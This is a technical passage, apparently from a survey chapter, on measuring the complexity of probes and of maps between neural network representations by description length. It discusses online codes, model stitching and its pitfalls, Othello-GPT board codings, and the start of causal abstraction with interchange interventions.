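The width of the prior also matters. In a variational code with a fixed normal prior, making the prior ten times as wide adds about 3.3 bits for every weight that the probe must specify precisely. The pruned part-of-speech probes for ELMo's layers 0 and 1 had about 17,000 and 40,000 weights. With such a prior and the same weights, widening it tenfold would have added about 57,000 bits for layer 0 and 133,000 for layer 1, almost cancelling layer 1's lead of 78,000 bits. Voita and Titov's method learns the scales of the weights, which partly protects against this problem.

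Scaling the inputs has a similar effect. Multiplying a representation by 100 doesn't change what it contains, but a linear probe then needs weights that are 100 times smaller and 100 times more precise. Under a fixed normal prior, the extra precision adds about 6.6 bits per weight. The online code has no explicit prior, but its initial weights and learning rate also suit inputs of a certain size. Standardising every coordinate to the same variance removes this dependence on scale, though it also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise.

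### Ten probe settings and five seeds

To test how far their results depended on the probe, Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units each. The largest of these ten probes had almost 40 times as many weights as the smallest. The table gives the range of online codelengths across the ten settings, in thousands of bits.

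| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163–173 | 275–438 |
| 1 | 87–96 | 477–790 |
| 2 | 107–116 | 696–1,016 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones in eight of the ten settings. The exceptions were the two probes with 50 units per layer, which were probably too small to memorise as many tags. The random tags had a longer codelength than the real ones in all ten settings. The order of the layers by codelength on real tags was also the same in every setting, and the three layers' codelength ranges don't overlap.

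The rankings were more stable than the sizes of the differences. On layer 1, the random tags took 5.4 times as many bits as the real ones with one probe and 8.8 times as many with another. A report that one map is "eight times as complex" as another therefore needs to state the probe's settings.

Changing the random seed across five runs had little effect on the codelengths, but it was enough to reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy.

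The ten probes in these tests varied in size, but all were networks of the same type, trained with the same optimiser and initial learning rate. None was linear, and no alternative prior was tested for the variational code. Switching between the two codes reversed a few close rankings in the paper's other experiments, so a larger change would probably reverse some rankings too.

### Fixing the family without charging for learning

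Xu and colleagues define usable information, also called $\mathcal{V}$-information, relative to a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$. It depends on $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$, the lowest expected loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ reaches on the label $Y$ given the representation $R$.

In the online code, every probe that encodes a block belongs to the family $\mathcal{V}$, so its expected loss on new labels can't be below $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$. The expected codelength for $n$ labels is therefore $n H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$ plus the extra bits used while the probe was still worse than the best member of the family. Usable information excludes these extra bits.

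The two measures therefore respond differently to a larger family. Adding predictors to $\mathcal{V}$ cannot raise $H_{\mathcal{V}}$, because the old predictors are still available, but it can raise the codelength, since a larger family may take longer to learn. On ELMo's layer 1, encoding the real tags took 96,000 bits with the largest probe and 87,000 with a much smaller one.

Usable information is also harder to estimate from a limited dataset when the probe family is large. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the family's ability to fit random noise. The estimate itself includes no penalty for the family's size.

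The result can also depend on the units of the target. Suppose $\mathcal{V}$ consists of linear maps that predict the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1/2. Xu and colleagues show that usable information, measured in nats, then equals $R^2$ times the total variance of $Y$, where $R^2$ is the share of that variance the map explains. Multiplying $Y$ by 10 therefore multiplies the usable information by 100 but leaves $R^2$ unchanged.

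### Comparing representations on a frontier

Pimentel and colleagues train many probes instead of choosing one, and plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for a representation form its frontier. The area under this frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, is a single score for the representation.

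They argue that optimising only for accuracy or only for simplicity leads to absurd results. The most accurate probe reveals more about the sentence than about the representation. The simplest probes favour a vector that only identifies the word, since a dictionary that looked up each word's tag in the training data was right for 86% of English words.

Surprisingly, when Pimentel and colleagues tested part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes were more accurate with fastText, and with the vectors that only identify words, than with BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm. They attribute this to the task being too easy, and recommend predicting a sentence's whole grammatical structure instead. On that task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText. They conclude that BERT encodes much more syntax, but in Marathi fastText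 was slightly ahead, at 0.27 against 0.25.

The frontier shows whether a ranking depends on how complex the probe is allowed to be. It still requires a measure of complexity, and the hypervolume also requires a limit on that measure. The researchers tried four measures, including the rank of the weight matrix and the probe's ability to memorise shuffled labels, and they accept that the choice of measure affects the findings. They advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves.

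### Choosing the probe by its evidence

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, give each representation the probe that suits it best. They score a probe specification $P$, meaning an architecture and a prior, by its Bayesian model evidence:

$$p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, P) = \int p(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid P)\, d\theta.$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the labels averaged over the prior, before any training. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability whatever its weights. One that is too flexible spreads its probability over many possible labellings, so the correct labelling gets little.

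The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength. The evidence is a product of predictive probabilities, each conditioned on the labels already sent, so this is the length of an online code that updates the posterior over the probe's parameters after every label. The variational codelength is an upper bound on this length.

The researchers chose between linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers, and tuned how strongly the prior pulled the weights towards zero. Across 28 tasks, the best choice varied with both the task and the representation. For tasks on words and grammatical relations, a network was usually best, except with random vectors. For two tasks on whole sentences, a linear probe was best for every representation, but the evidence was hardly higher than for random vectors. The linear probes were probably ignoring the representations and predicting the most common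 answer.

A pretrained representation never had less evidence than a random one. This is a weak test because the random vectors were new for every example and contained no information. An untrained network would have been a stronger baseline because it preserves much of its input.

If Alice picks the best specification, she also needs bits to tell Bob which one she chose. For three architectures, she needs less than two bits. But Immer and colleagues also tried tuning a separate prior strength for every weight of a linear probe. This fits the prior itself to the labels, and the maximised evidence doesn't include the bits needed to describe that prior.

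### Switching between probes

Online codelengths are easier to combine because they depend only on each probe's predicted probabilities. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (Li, Bornschein and Hutter, 2023) runs $K$ probes side by side and encodes each label with a weighted average of their predictions.

The weights start out equal. Suppose there are two probes, and they give the correct label probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so the label takes 0.74 bits. Each probe's weight is then multiplied by the probability it gave, which changes the weights from 1/2 each to 2/3 and 1/3. Before the next label, a small share of the weight moves between the probes, so that one with a poor start can catch up. Summed over every possible sequence $\xi$ of probes, the codelength is

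$$L_{\text{switch}} = -\log_2 \sum_{\xi_{1:n}} \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x_t, \hat{\theta}_{\xi_t})\, p(\xi_t \mid \xi_{t-1}),$$

where $\hat{\theta}_{\xi_t}$ are the chosen probe's weights after training on the earlier labels, and $p(\xi_t \mid \xi_{t-1})$ is the agreed probability of keeping or changing the probe.

A large set of probes therefore adds little to the codelength. Averaging over $K$ probes without switching takes at most $\log_2 K$ bits more than the best single probe, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 probes. The number of bits that switching adds grows only logarithmically with $n$. Switching usually saves more bits than it adds, because simple probes tend to be better with few labels and complex ones with many. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the total loss relative to the best weights in hindsight, but its assumptions don't hold for neural networks.

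One study tested image networks on 19 datasets, with readouts ranging from linear probes to networks with seven hidden layers. Deeper readouts were most useful for tasks such as counting objects or judging distances. When the image networks were ranked by accuracy, their order depended on the readout. A ResNet-50 trained on labelled images came third of six with linear probes and fifth with deeper ones. But the four lowest average ranks under linear probing lay between 3.82 and 4.53, and a difference had to reach 1.89 to be significant, so this change in order could be due to chance.

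Of these proposals, switching seems the most useful for measuring how complex a map is. Including an unsuitable probe adds at most a few bits to the codelength. Switching doesn't help if the set contains no suitable probe, and each probe's codelength still depends on its optimiser.

### Optimal codes for transformers

One could try to remove the dependence on the family by using a code that can express any pattern. Shaw and colleagues study whether this is possible for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They call a two-part code universal if its shortest codelength for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of every other two-part code. Up to a constant, this shortest codelength equals

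$$\min_f \left[ K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f) \right],$$

where $f$ ranges over all computable predictors.

No finite transformer can represent all of them, so Shaw and colleagues prove a weaker result. They show that there is a family of codes whose shortest codelength approaches this minimum, up to a constant, as the transformer's time and memory grow. In their construction, most of the weights act as an interpreter, and trainable vectors placed before the input contain the program. The prior gives a network running a program of $|z|$ bits a description of $|z|$ bits. They also prove that codes suited to gradient descent can approach the minimum in this way. The prior for these codes is a mixture of normal distributions shared by many weights, so weights take fewer bits to describe if they cluster around a few values.

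These theorems concern the shortest codelength, which training may not find. To test whether it does, the researchers trained transformers to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They started one network from random weights and another from a solution they had built with a compiler.

| Starting weights | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on test strings outside the training distribution |
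|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled solution | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The objective was the same in both cases, but the model part differed by a factor of about 3,200. Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause in a simpler experiment, in which a small two-layer network had to reproduce its input. After a random start, the learned prior collapsed to a single peak, whereas a solution they had worked out by hand used several narrow peaks.

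A researcher who had only the randomly initialised network would have concluded that the task needs millions of bits. That codelength would have been a valid but very loose upper bound. Codelengths can therefore rank two maps in the wrong order if the optimiser finds a good solution for only one of them.

### The Othello board in two codings

The choice of labels can matter as much as the choice of probe. Othello is played on a board of 64 squares, where players place black and white discs and turn over their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board, then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty.

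Non-linear probes recovered the Othello board state well, but linear probes did not. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the non-linear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained model. The trained network seemed to represent the board in a form that only a fairly complicated map could recover.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes then reached high accuracy by the fourth layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5%, with the highest in the deeper layers. *MetaOthello* (2026) found that the linear coding also works in models trained on more than one variant of Othello.

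The two codings differ by a single multiplication. For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. The disc is black when $ms = 1$ and white when $ms = -1$. A linear probe can add $m$ and $s$ but can't multiply them.

The Othello studies report accuracies, not codelengths, but an invented example shows how much the codelength could differ between the two sets of labels. Suppose a linear probe is right about 75% of the squares with the old labels and 99% with the new ones. If it always gives its top answer a probability equal to its accuracy and divides the rest equally between the other two answers, encoding a square's label takes 1.06 bits on average with the old labels and 0.09 with the new. Over 10,000 boards, the difference is about 620,000 bits, even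 though one line of code can convert one set of labels into the other.

A non-linear probe can learn the multiplication, but the original study trained a separate probe for each square. Each probe would have to learn the same rule, so a codelength would include it 64 times. If the probe family computed $s$ once and shared it between squares, the codelength would include the rule only once.

The same board can seem close to the network's representation or far from it, depending on which variables the researcher uses to describe the board. Trying several codings is reasonable, as long as the codelength includes the bits needed to specify the chosen one. If Alice and Bob agree on a list of 100 codings in advance, naming the best one takes about 6.6 bits. If the researcher invents a coding after seeing the results, the codelength must include the coding's full description.

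### What to fix and what to report

A codelength for a map should come with enough detail for someone else to compute it again:

- the probe family, including every architecture and size that the researcher tried
- the prior or the initial weights, and the scaling of the representation
- the optimiser, learning rate, stopping rule and random seeds
- the coding of the target, including its units if it is numerical

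Codelengths are comparable only if the probe family, the prior, the wording of the target and the dataset are all the same. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained networks to combine the results of simulated studies. On data where random error played a larger part, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest $R^2$ achievable from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the lower score didn't mean that the representation had become worse.

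The researcher should then repeat the comparison with different kinds of probe, such as a linear probe, a deep network and a nearest-neighbour method, because changing only the width of a network is too weak a test. If the order of the maps stays the same, the result probably doesn't depend on one convenient choice of probe. If the order changes, the researcher should publish each order and limit the claim to a specific probe family, for example that map A is simpler than map B for linear probes.

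## From one concept to a whole representation: pricing the map between two models

A part-of-speech tag is one of 45 options, so a probe can give each option a probability. When the target is another network's representation, each input instead has a vector of perhaps 1,000 real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so sending it exactly could take infinitely many bits. Alice and Bob can avoid this by rounding the vectors to an agreed precision, or Alice can send only the outputs that the second network produces from its vectors.

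### Encoding the second network's vectors

Suppose Bob has network A's vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and Alice wants to send him network B's vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the same inputs. Each of B's vectors has $d$ coordinates, and Alice rounds every coordinate to the nearest multiple of $\delta$. A map $f$ predicts $z_i$ from $x_i$, and Alice and Bob treat its errors as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the codelength is approximately

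$$L_{\text{vector}} = L(f) + nd\,\log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{\delta} + \frac{\log_2 e}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i - f(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the model part, and the other two make up the data part. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of code and points out that its length is infinite without rounding.

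Suppose B's coordinates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and $\delta$ is 0.01. Without a map, encoding a coordinate takes 8.7 bits on average. A map whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces this to 5.4 bits. If $\delta$ is 0.001 instead, the averages are 12.0 and 8.7 bits. The map saves 3.3 bits per coordinate in both cases, but the compression ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4. A compression ratio for vectors therefore means little unless the researcher also states the precision $\delta$.

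The precision $\delta$ also limits how much an exact map can save. If B's vectors were an exact rotation of A's, every extra digit would add to the saving, so the researcher could make the saving as large as they liked by choosing a smaller $\delta$. A sensible choice is the coarsest rounding that leaves B's outputs almost unchanged.

The online code works much as it does for tags. No uniform code exists over all real numbers, so Alice and Bob encode the first block with a normal distribution whose mean and spread they agreed on in advance. For each later block, they fit both the map and $\sigma$ to the earlier blocks. They should estimate $\sigma$ from examples that the map didn't train on, because an overfitted map's training errors would make $\sigma$ too small. Errors on new examples would then be many standard deviations wide, and an error of ten standard deviations adds 72 bits for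 a single coordinate.

This codelength doesn't account for how B uses its vectors. B's later layers might be unaffected by a direction in which the vectors vary a lot and depend on one in which they vary little. A map that predicts only the large variation would then have a short codelength, even though B couldn't use the predictions.

### Encoding the second network's outputs

For the alternative, Bob also has B's later layers. Let $y_i$ be the output that B normally gives for input $i$, such as the class it chooses for an image, and let $p_B(y \mid v)$ be the probability of $y$ when B's later layers receive the vector $v$. The codelength is

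$$L_{\text{output}} = L(f) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_B\big(y_i \mid f(x_i)\big).$$

The outputs are discrete, so Alice doesn't need to round them. She can also send the correct labels instead of B's outputs. The code then measures how well A's early layers and B's later layers solve the task together.

This codelength depends only on the information in B's vectors that affects the outputs on the chosen dataset. The map's predictions don't have to look like vectors that B would produce, as long as they lead to the right outputs.

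Outputs also provide much less evidence about the map. In the example above, the map saves 3.3 bits on each coordinate, or 3,300 bits for a vector with 1,000 coordinates. If B sorts images into ten classes, a map that predicts only B's outputs can save at most 3.3 bits per image compared with the uniform code. A complicated map is therefore much harder to justify with outputs than with vectors.

### How many bits a linear map takes

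Researchers often describe a linear map between two networks as simple. Under the standard asymptotic result, each identifiable parameter adds roughly $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to the model part of the description length, or about 10 bits with a million pairs of vectors. The table gives the resulting estimates for maps between two 1,000-dimensional spaces.

| Map | Free parameters | Model part (bits) |
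|---|---|---|
| Any linear map | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Rotation | 499,500 | 5,000,000 |
| Linear map of rank 10 | 19,900 | 198,000 |
| Permutation of the coordinates | none | 8,500 |

A rotation must preserve lengths and angles, which removes about half of the free parameters. A rank-10 map passes all its information through ten numbers, so it has $10 \times (1{,}000 + 1{,}000 - 10)$ free parameters. A permutation only reorders the coordinates, and specifying one of the $1{,}000!$ possible orders takes $\log_2(1{,}000!)$ bits.

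All four maps are linear, but the longest description is more than 1,000 times as long as the shortest, so linearity alone is a poor guide to a map's complexity.

These figures are only a guide, because the asymptotic result leaves out a constant that depends on the prior and the noise. For a linear map with independent inputs of variance 1 and a normal prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight, the model part is about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + n\tau^2/\sigma^2)$ bits per weight. If $\tau^2$ is 0.001, each weight takes 8.3 bits when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 11.6 bits when $\sigma$ is 0.01, because a more accurate map needs more precise weights.

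The model part is also small compared with the data part. Saving 3.3 bits on each of a billion coordinates saves 3.3 billion bits, and describing the full linear map takes only 0.3% as many. A general linear map takes 5 million more bits to describe than a rotation, but it gives a shorter total codelength if its errors are just 0.35% smaller. The total codelength will therefore often favour the general map even when a rotation is almost as accurate. To compare the maps' complexity, a researcher should fix the error each map must reach and report the model part separately, as with surplus description length.

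### Model stitching

Researchers usually compare networks through such maps without counting bits. The best-known method is model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general way of comparing networks. It works as follows:

1. Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze their weights.
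2. Keep A's layers up to some point and B's layers after the matching point.
3. Put a stitching map between them. For image networks, this is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image.
4. Train only the stitching map, using the task's training data.
5. Measure the test error of the combined network and subtract B's own test error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

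In symbols, with $A_{\le \ell}$ for A's layers up to $\ell$, $B_{>\ell}$ for B's layers after it and $\mathcal{S}$ for the allowed stitching maps, the penalty is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}\big(B_{>\ell} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathcal{L}(B).$$

A penalty near zero means B can do its task with A's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi found near-zero penalties for some early layers of networks trained on different sets of photographs.

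Bansal and colleagues found that when image networks had the same architecture but different random seeds, the early layers of one could replace those of another at any depth, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most about three percentage points. It fell by at most about five points when one network was trained with labels and the other had learned its features without them. Better representations also improved weaker networks. A network trained on 10,000 images made fewer mistakes when they stitched in the early layers of a network trained on 25,000.

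They restricted the stitching map because a powerful enough map could turn any representation into any other. As a check, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially for later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure "unwanted learning".

The restriction is only a convention, and nobody penalizes the map for its size. The widest layers of a standard ResNet-18, the image network in most of their CIFAR-10 experiments, have 512 channels, so a 1×1 convolution between two of them has 262,144 weights. With 50,000 training images, the asymptotic result would give a model part of about 2 million bits, compared with 166,000 for sending all the labels with the uniform code. The true model part is probably far smaller, because most weights don't need that much precision.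 Still, a linear stitching map isn't necessarily small relative to the task.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tried narrower families of maps. They cite earlier work reporting that a permutation isn't enough to match two networks. On later layers, however, rotations were as accurate as the best linear maps when both were fitted directly to the vectors. This suggests that about half of a linear map's parameters are unnecessary there. They also tested low-rank and sparse maps, which could reduce the number of bits much further.

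### When a successful stitch misleads

There are two common ways to train a stitching map. Task-loss matching trains it to make the combined network's outputs correct, which corresponds to $L_{\text{output}}$. Direct matching trains it to reproduce B's own vectors, which corresponds to $L_{\text{vector}}$. Both training objectives omit the $L(f)$ term.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested both methods on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers. For each layer, they asked which layer of the same network was most similar to it, which should always be the layer itself. They then repeated the test between networks with different seeds, where the answer should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method chose the right layer. The score for direct matching can be either the distance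 between the vectors or the accuracy of the combined network.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |

Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to a different layer than to itself. To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish B's normal vectors from unusual ones. The detectors could usually separate the stitched vectors from the normal ones completely, even though the combined network was accurate. The map had learned to produce unusual vectors that still gave the right outputs. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and started training from a map that left the vectors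 unchanged.

But direct matching can be too strict. In Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments, it made the combined network much less accurate than task-loss matching did at several layers, probably because it treats all errors in B's vectors alike. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes both criticisms and proposes a compromise in which the stitched vectors must produce the right activations in B's later layers, up to the last one before the output.

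Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found a different problem in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then trained a stitching map to turn each of the ten colours into one of the ten digits. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The patches contained no digits, so the colour network couldn't have passed on any information about shape.

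Smith and colleagues also replaced the first network with clusters of random vectors and stitched these into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The combined network classified the clusters with 100% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network on photographs. In another experiment, they stitched a network trained on photographs into one trained on birdsong. They suggest that the stitches succeed because both representations form well-separated clusters, and accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters.

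A third problem is that the map can use information that A doesn't use. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses the term "behavioural null space" for the directions in which A's vectors can change without affecting A's behaviour. A stitching map can read from these directions, so a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks rely on the same information. The map also doesn't have to reproduce all the variation in B's vectors, because one suitable vector for each behaviour is enough.

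In one of Grant's experiments, small recurrent networks had to count up to 20 objects and then produce the same number of tokens. Stitching between them worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map. A method that swaps information in both directions and discourages the use of null-space directions needed about four dimensions. A general rank-2 map between these 128-dimensional networks has 508 free parameters, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted linear map. The stitch's shorter codelength would therefore make it look better, even though it transfers less of what the networks represent.

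The two kinds of codelength would catch different problems:

| Problem | Codelength of B's outputs | Codelength of B's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The map produces unnatural vectors | Misses it | Catches it, because the errors are large |
| Only the clusters match | Misses it | Catches it with a suitable control |
| The map reads A's null space | Misses it | Misses it |
| The map omits variation in B's vectors | Misses it | Catches it, because the variation stays in the data part |

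In the colour experiment, there are 10! ways to pair ten colours with ten digits, and specifying one takes only 21.8 bits. A short codelength for the outputs would correctly reflect the simple relation between the two sets of categories, but it wouldn't show that the networks represent the same things. To measure the codelength of B's vectors instead, a researcher could pair each colour patch with an image of the assigned digit. The colour would predict B's average vector for that digit, but not how the vector varies with the slant or thickness of the digit in each image. Shuffling the pairs within each digit would leave the codelength about the same, which would show that only the categories match.

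Neither codelength can detect the use of null-space directions, because both depend only on what A's vectors contain. As with probes, testing whether A uses the information requires an intervention.

### The two directions can differ

A map from A to B can take few bits even when the map from B to A takes many. Bansal and colleagues describe a representation with 1,000 random coordinates added to it. Recovering the original is easy, because the map only has to drop the extra coordinates. No map from the original can predict those coordinates, so if they have a standard deviation of 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, Alice needs about 8,700 bits per vector to send them.

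This difference would barely affect a codelength for outputs, because the later layers of the larger network presumably don't use random coordinates, so the map can replace them with zeros. Stitching penalties can still differ between directions for other reasons. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for example, representations from wide networks improved narrow networks, but representations from narrow networks did not improve wide ones.

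*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* therefore defines a separate map and error for each direction. It also shows that the error after stitching can be bounded using kernel alignment, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one representation match those in the other. Information imbalance, another directional measure, needs no trained map. It checks whether points that are close together in A are also close together in B. The score is near 0 if they are and near 1 if A gives no information about B. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a closely related measure. Such scores can show that one representation contains more information than another, but not how many bits a map between them would take.

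Information distance combines the two directions into one number. Let $K(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. Up to a logarithmic term, the information distance between $x$ and $y$ is

$$E(x, y) = \max\{K(y \mid x),\, K(x \mid y)\}.$$

Here $x$ could be all of A's rounded vectors and $y$ all of B's. The distance is the length of the longer of the two descriptions, so it is large whenever either representation contains much that the other lacks. By this measure, a list of molecular velocities is far from the gas's temperature, even though a short formula computes the temperature from the velocities. Reporting the description length in each direction is therefore more informative than reporting the distance. Nobody can compute the distance exactly, and it ignores computing time, so a short program counts as short even if it would take centuries to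 run.

### Do independently trained networks converge?

If independently trained networks learned similar representations, the maps between them might be short. Bansal and colleagues call this similarity the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, and interpret their low stitching penalties as evidence for it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different tasks and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

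Smith and colleagues strongly dispute that convergence explains their own stitches. Clustered noise can't share a model of reality with a network trained on photographs, yet the stitch between them succeeded. This is a good reason not to treat successful stitching as evidence of convergence, but it doesn't refute the convergence hypothesis. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Huh and colleagues rely mainly on similarities in how representations arrange their inputs and use stitching only as supporting evidence.

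The 2026 conference version of *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* replies that ordinary stitching is at fault because it doesn't test for invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. A colour network may treat a 3 and an 8 on the same background alike, while a digit network treats a red 3 and a green 3 alike. Stitching that took these invariances into account could distinguish the two networks. This seems a fair diagnosis of the colour experiment, and it supports Smith and colleagues' warning about ordinary stitching.

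Jha and colleagues provided another kind of evidence in 2025 by translating text embeddings, the vectors that models assign to pieces of text, from one model's space to another's without any paired examples. This result is harder to explain by clustering alone. If the clusters in both spaces were placed at random, there would be no way to tell which cluster in one space matched which in the other. The two spaces must therefore share some structure that identifies the match.

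Even so, translation without pairs doesn't show that the map has a short description. The method uses samples of both models' vectors, and the shape of the two collections may be enough to determine even a complicated map. Bob has only A's vectors, so he can't work out the map this way. Alice would have to send it or let him learn it from the pairs she has already sent.

Other results suggest that convergence depends on the circumstances. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* derives an exact formula for the alignment of independently trained linear networks and concludes that alignment depends on the amount and quality of their training data. Grant compared recurrent networks and transformers that had learned the same counting task with more than 99.99% accuracy. Their internal states scored as similar on two standard measures, but swapping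 information between the two kinds of network worked poorly. The recurrent networks keep a running count, whereas the transformers recompute it at every step. Two models that behave identically can therefore still need a complicated map between their internal states, if a useful map exists at all.

None of these studies reports how many bits its map takes. Nobody seems to have published a codelength for a stitching map between two networks, although one may exist. The evidence for convergence therefore shows that certain kinds of maps work, but not how complex they are.

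### A codelength for the map from sentences to vectors

The closest measurement comes from Elmoznino and colleagues, who use description length to define compositionality, the property that the meaning of a whole depends in a simple way on its parts. They consider descriptions of a set of vectors $Z$ that first give each vector a short "sentence" of discrete symbols and then use a map $f$ to turn the sentences $W$ into vectors. Once Bob has the sentences, the remaining codelength is

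$$K(Z \mid W) = K(f) + K(Z \mid W, f),$$

where the first term is the length of the map and the second corrects its errors. Compositionality is the ratio $K(Z)/K(Z \mid W)$. It is high when the vectors are hard to describe on their own but follow from the sentences by a short and accurate map.

Suppose there are ten words and every sentence has four of them. An arbitrary map needs an entry for each of the 10,000 possible sentences. If the map instead gives each word its own vector and joins the four vectors together, it needs only ten entries. As sentences get longer, the number of entries in an arbitrary map grows exponentially, but the simpler map still needs only ten.

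Elmoznino and colleagues measured $K(Z \mid W)$ with an online code in two experiments where the sentences were already fixed. In the first, pairs of artificial agents invented a language to describe objects. With ordinary training, the ratio was 1, its lowest possible value, so the sentences didn't help compress the objects. The code was much shorter when the researchers periodically reset the agents and trained them on the previous generation's language, which favours languages that are easy to learn.

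The second experiment used real representations. The researchers machine-translated English photo captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese, then used a multilingual model to get a vector for each sentence. The codelengths for the five languages were very similar, with Japanese slightly shorter than the rest. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that the maps from sentences to meanings are about equally complex in all five.

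The codelengths alone don't establish this, because they include the bits that correct the map's errors. A language with a simpler map but larger errors could have the same total. A better comparison would subtract the bits needed at the final loss, which is how *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* estimates the length of a trained model. The setup may also have made the languages look more alike than they are, since every caption was a translation of the same English text and a single model produced all the vectors.

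The same method would work for two networks, A and B, if A's vectors replaced the sentences. The researcher would state the precision of B's vectors, measure the online codelength in both directions, and subtract the data part at a common error level. Repeating this for permutations, rotations, low-rank maps and general linear maps would show how many bits it takes to describe the networks' similarity.

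## Why an unrestricted map can match almost anything

The colour network and the digit network could be stitched together even though they shared little more than having ten clusters each. A stricter test might rule out such cases by requiring a map both to produce the right outputs and to predict what happens when someone changes a network's internal state. The theory behind this test, causal abstraction, usually compares a network with an algorithm (a series of steps with named variables) rather than with a second network.

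### Swapping internal states

Suppose a network takes two pairs of shapes as input and must output yes if both pairs contain matching shapes or neither does. One algorithm for this task computes a variable $B_1$, which records whether the shapes in the first pair match, and a variable $B_2$, which does the same for the second pair. It outputs yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this example to explain what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Some part of the network's state must correspond to each variable, and changing that part must have the same effect as changing the variable.

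Researchers check this with interchange interventions, which copy a value from one run into another. Suppose the base input is two squares and two circles, so both pairs match and the answer is yes. The source input is a square, a triangle and two circles, so $B_1$ is "different". Copying this value into the base run changes the algorithm's answer to no. If the network implements the algorithm, copying the corresponding part of its state must also change its answer to no.

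That part is rarely a neat set of neurons, so researchers train an alignment map $\phi$ to find it. The map is an invertible function that turns a layer's activation vector into an equally long list of new coordinates, some of which they assign to $B_1$. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and apply $\phi$ to the two activation vectors.
2. Replace the base input's coordinates for $B_1$ with the source input's.
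3. Apply $\phi^{-1}$ to the result and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

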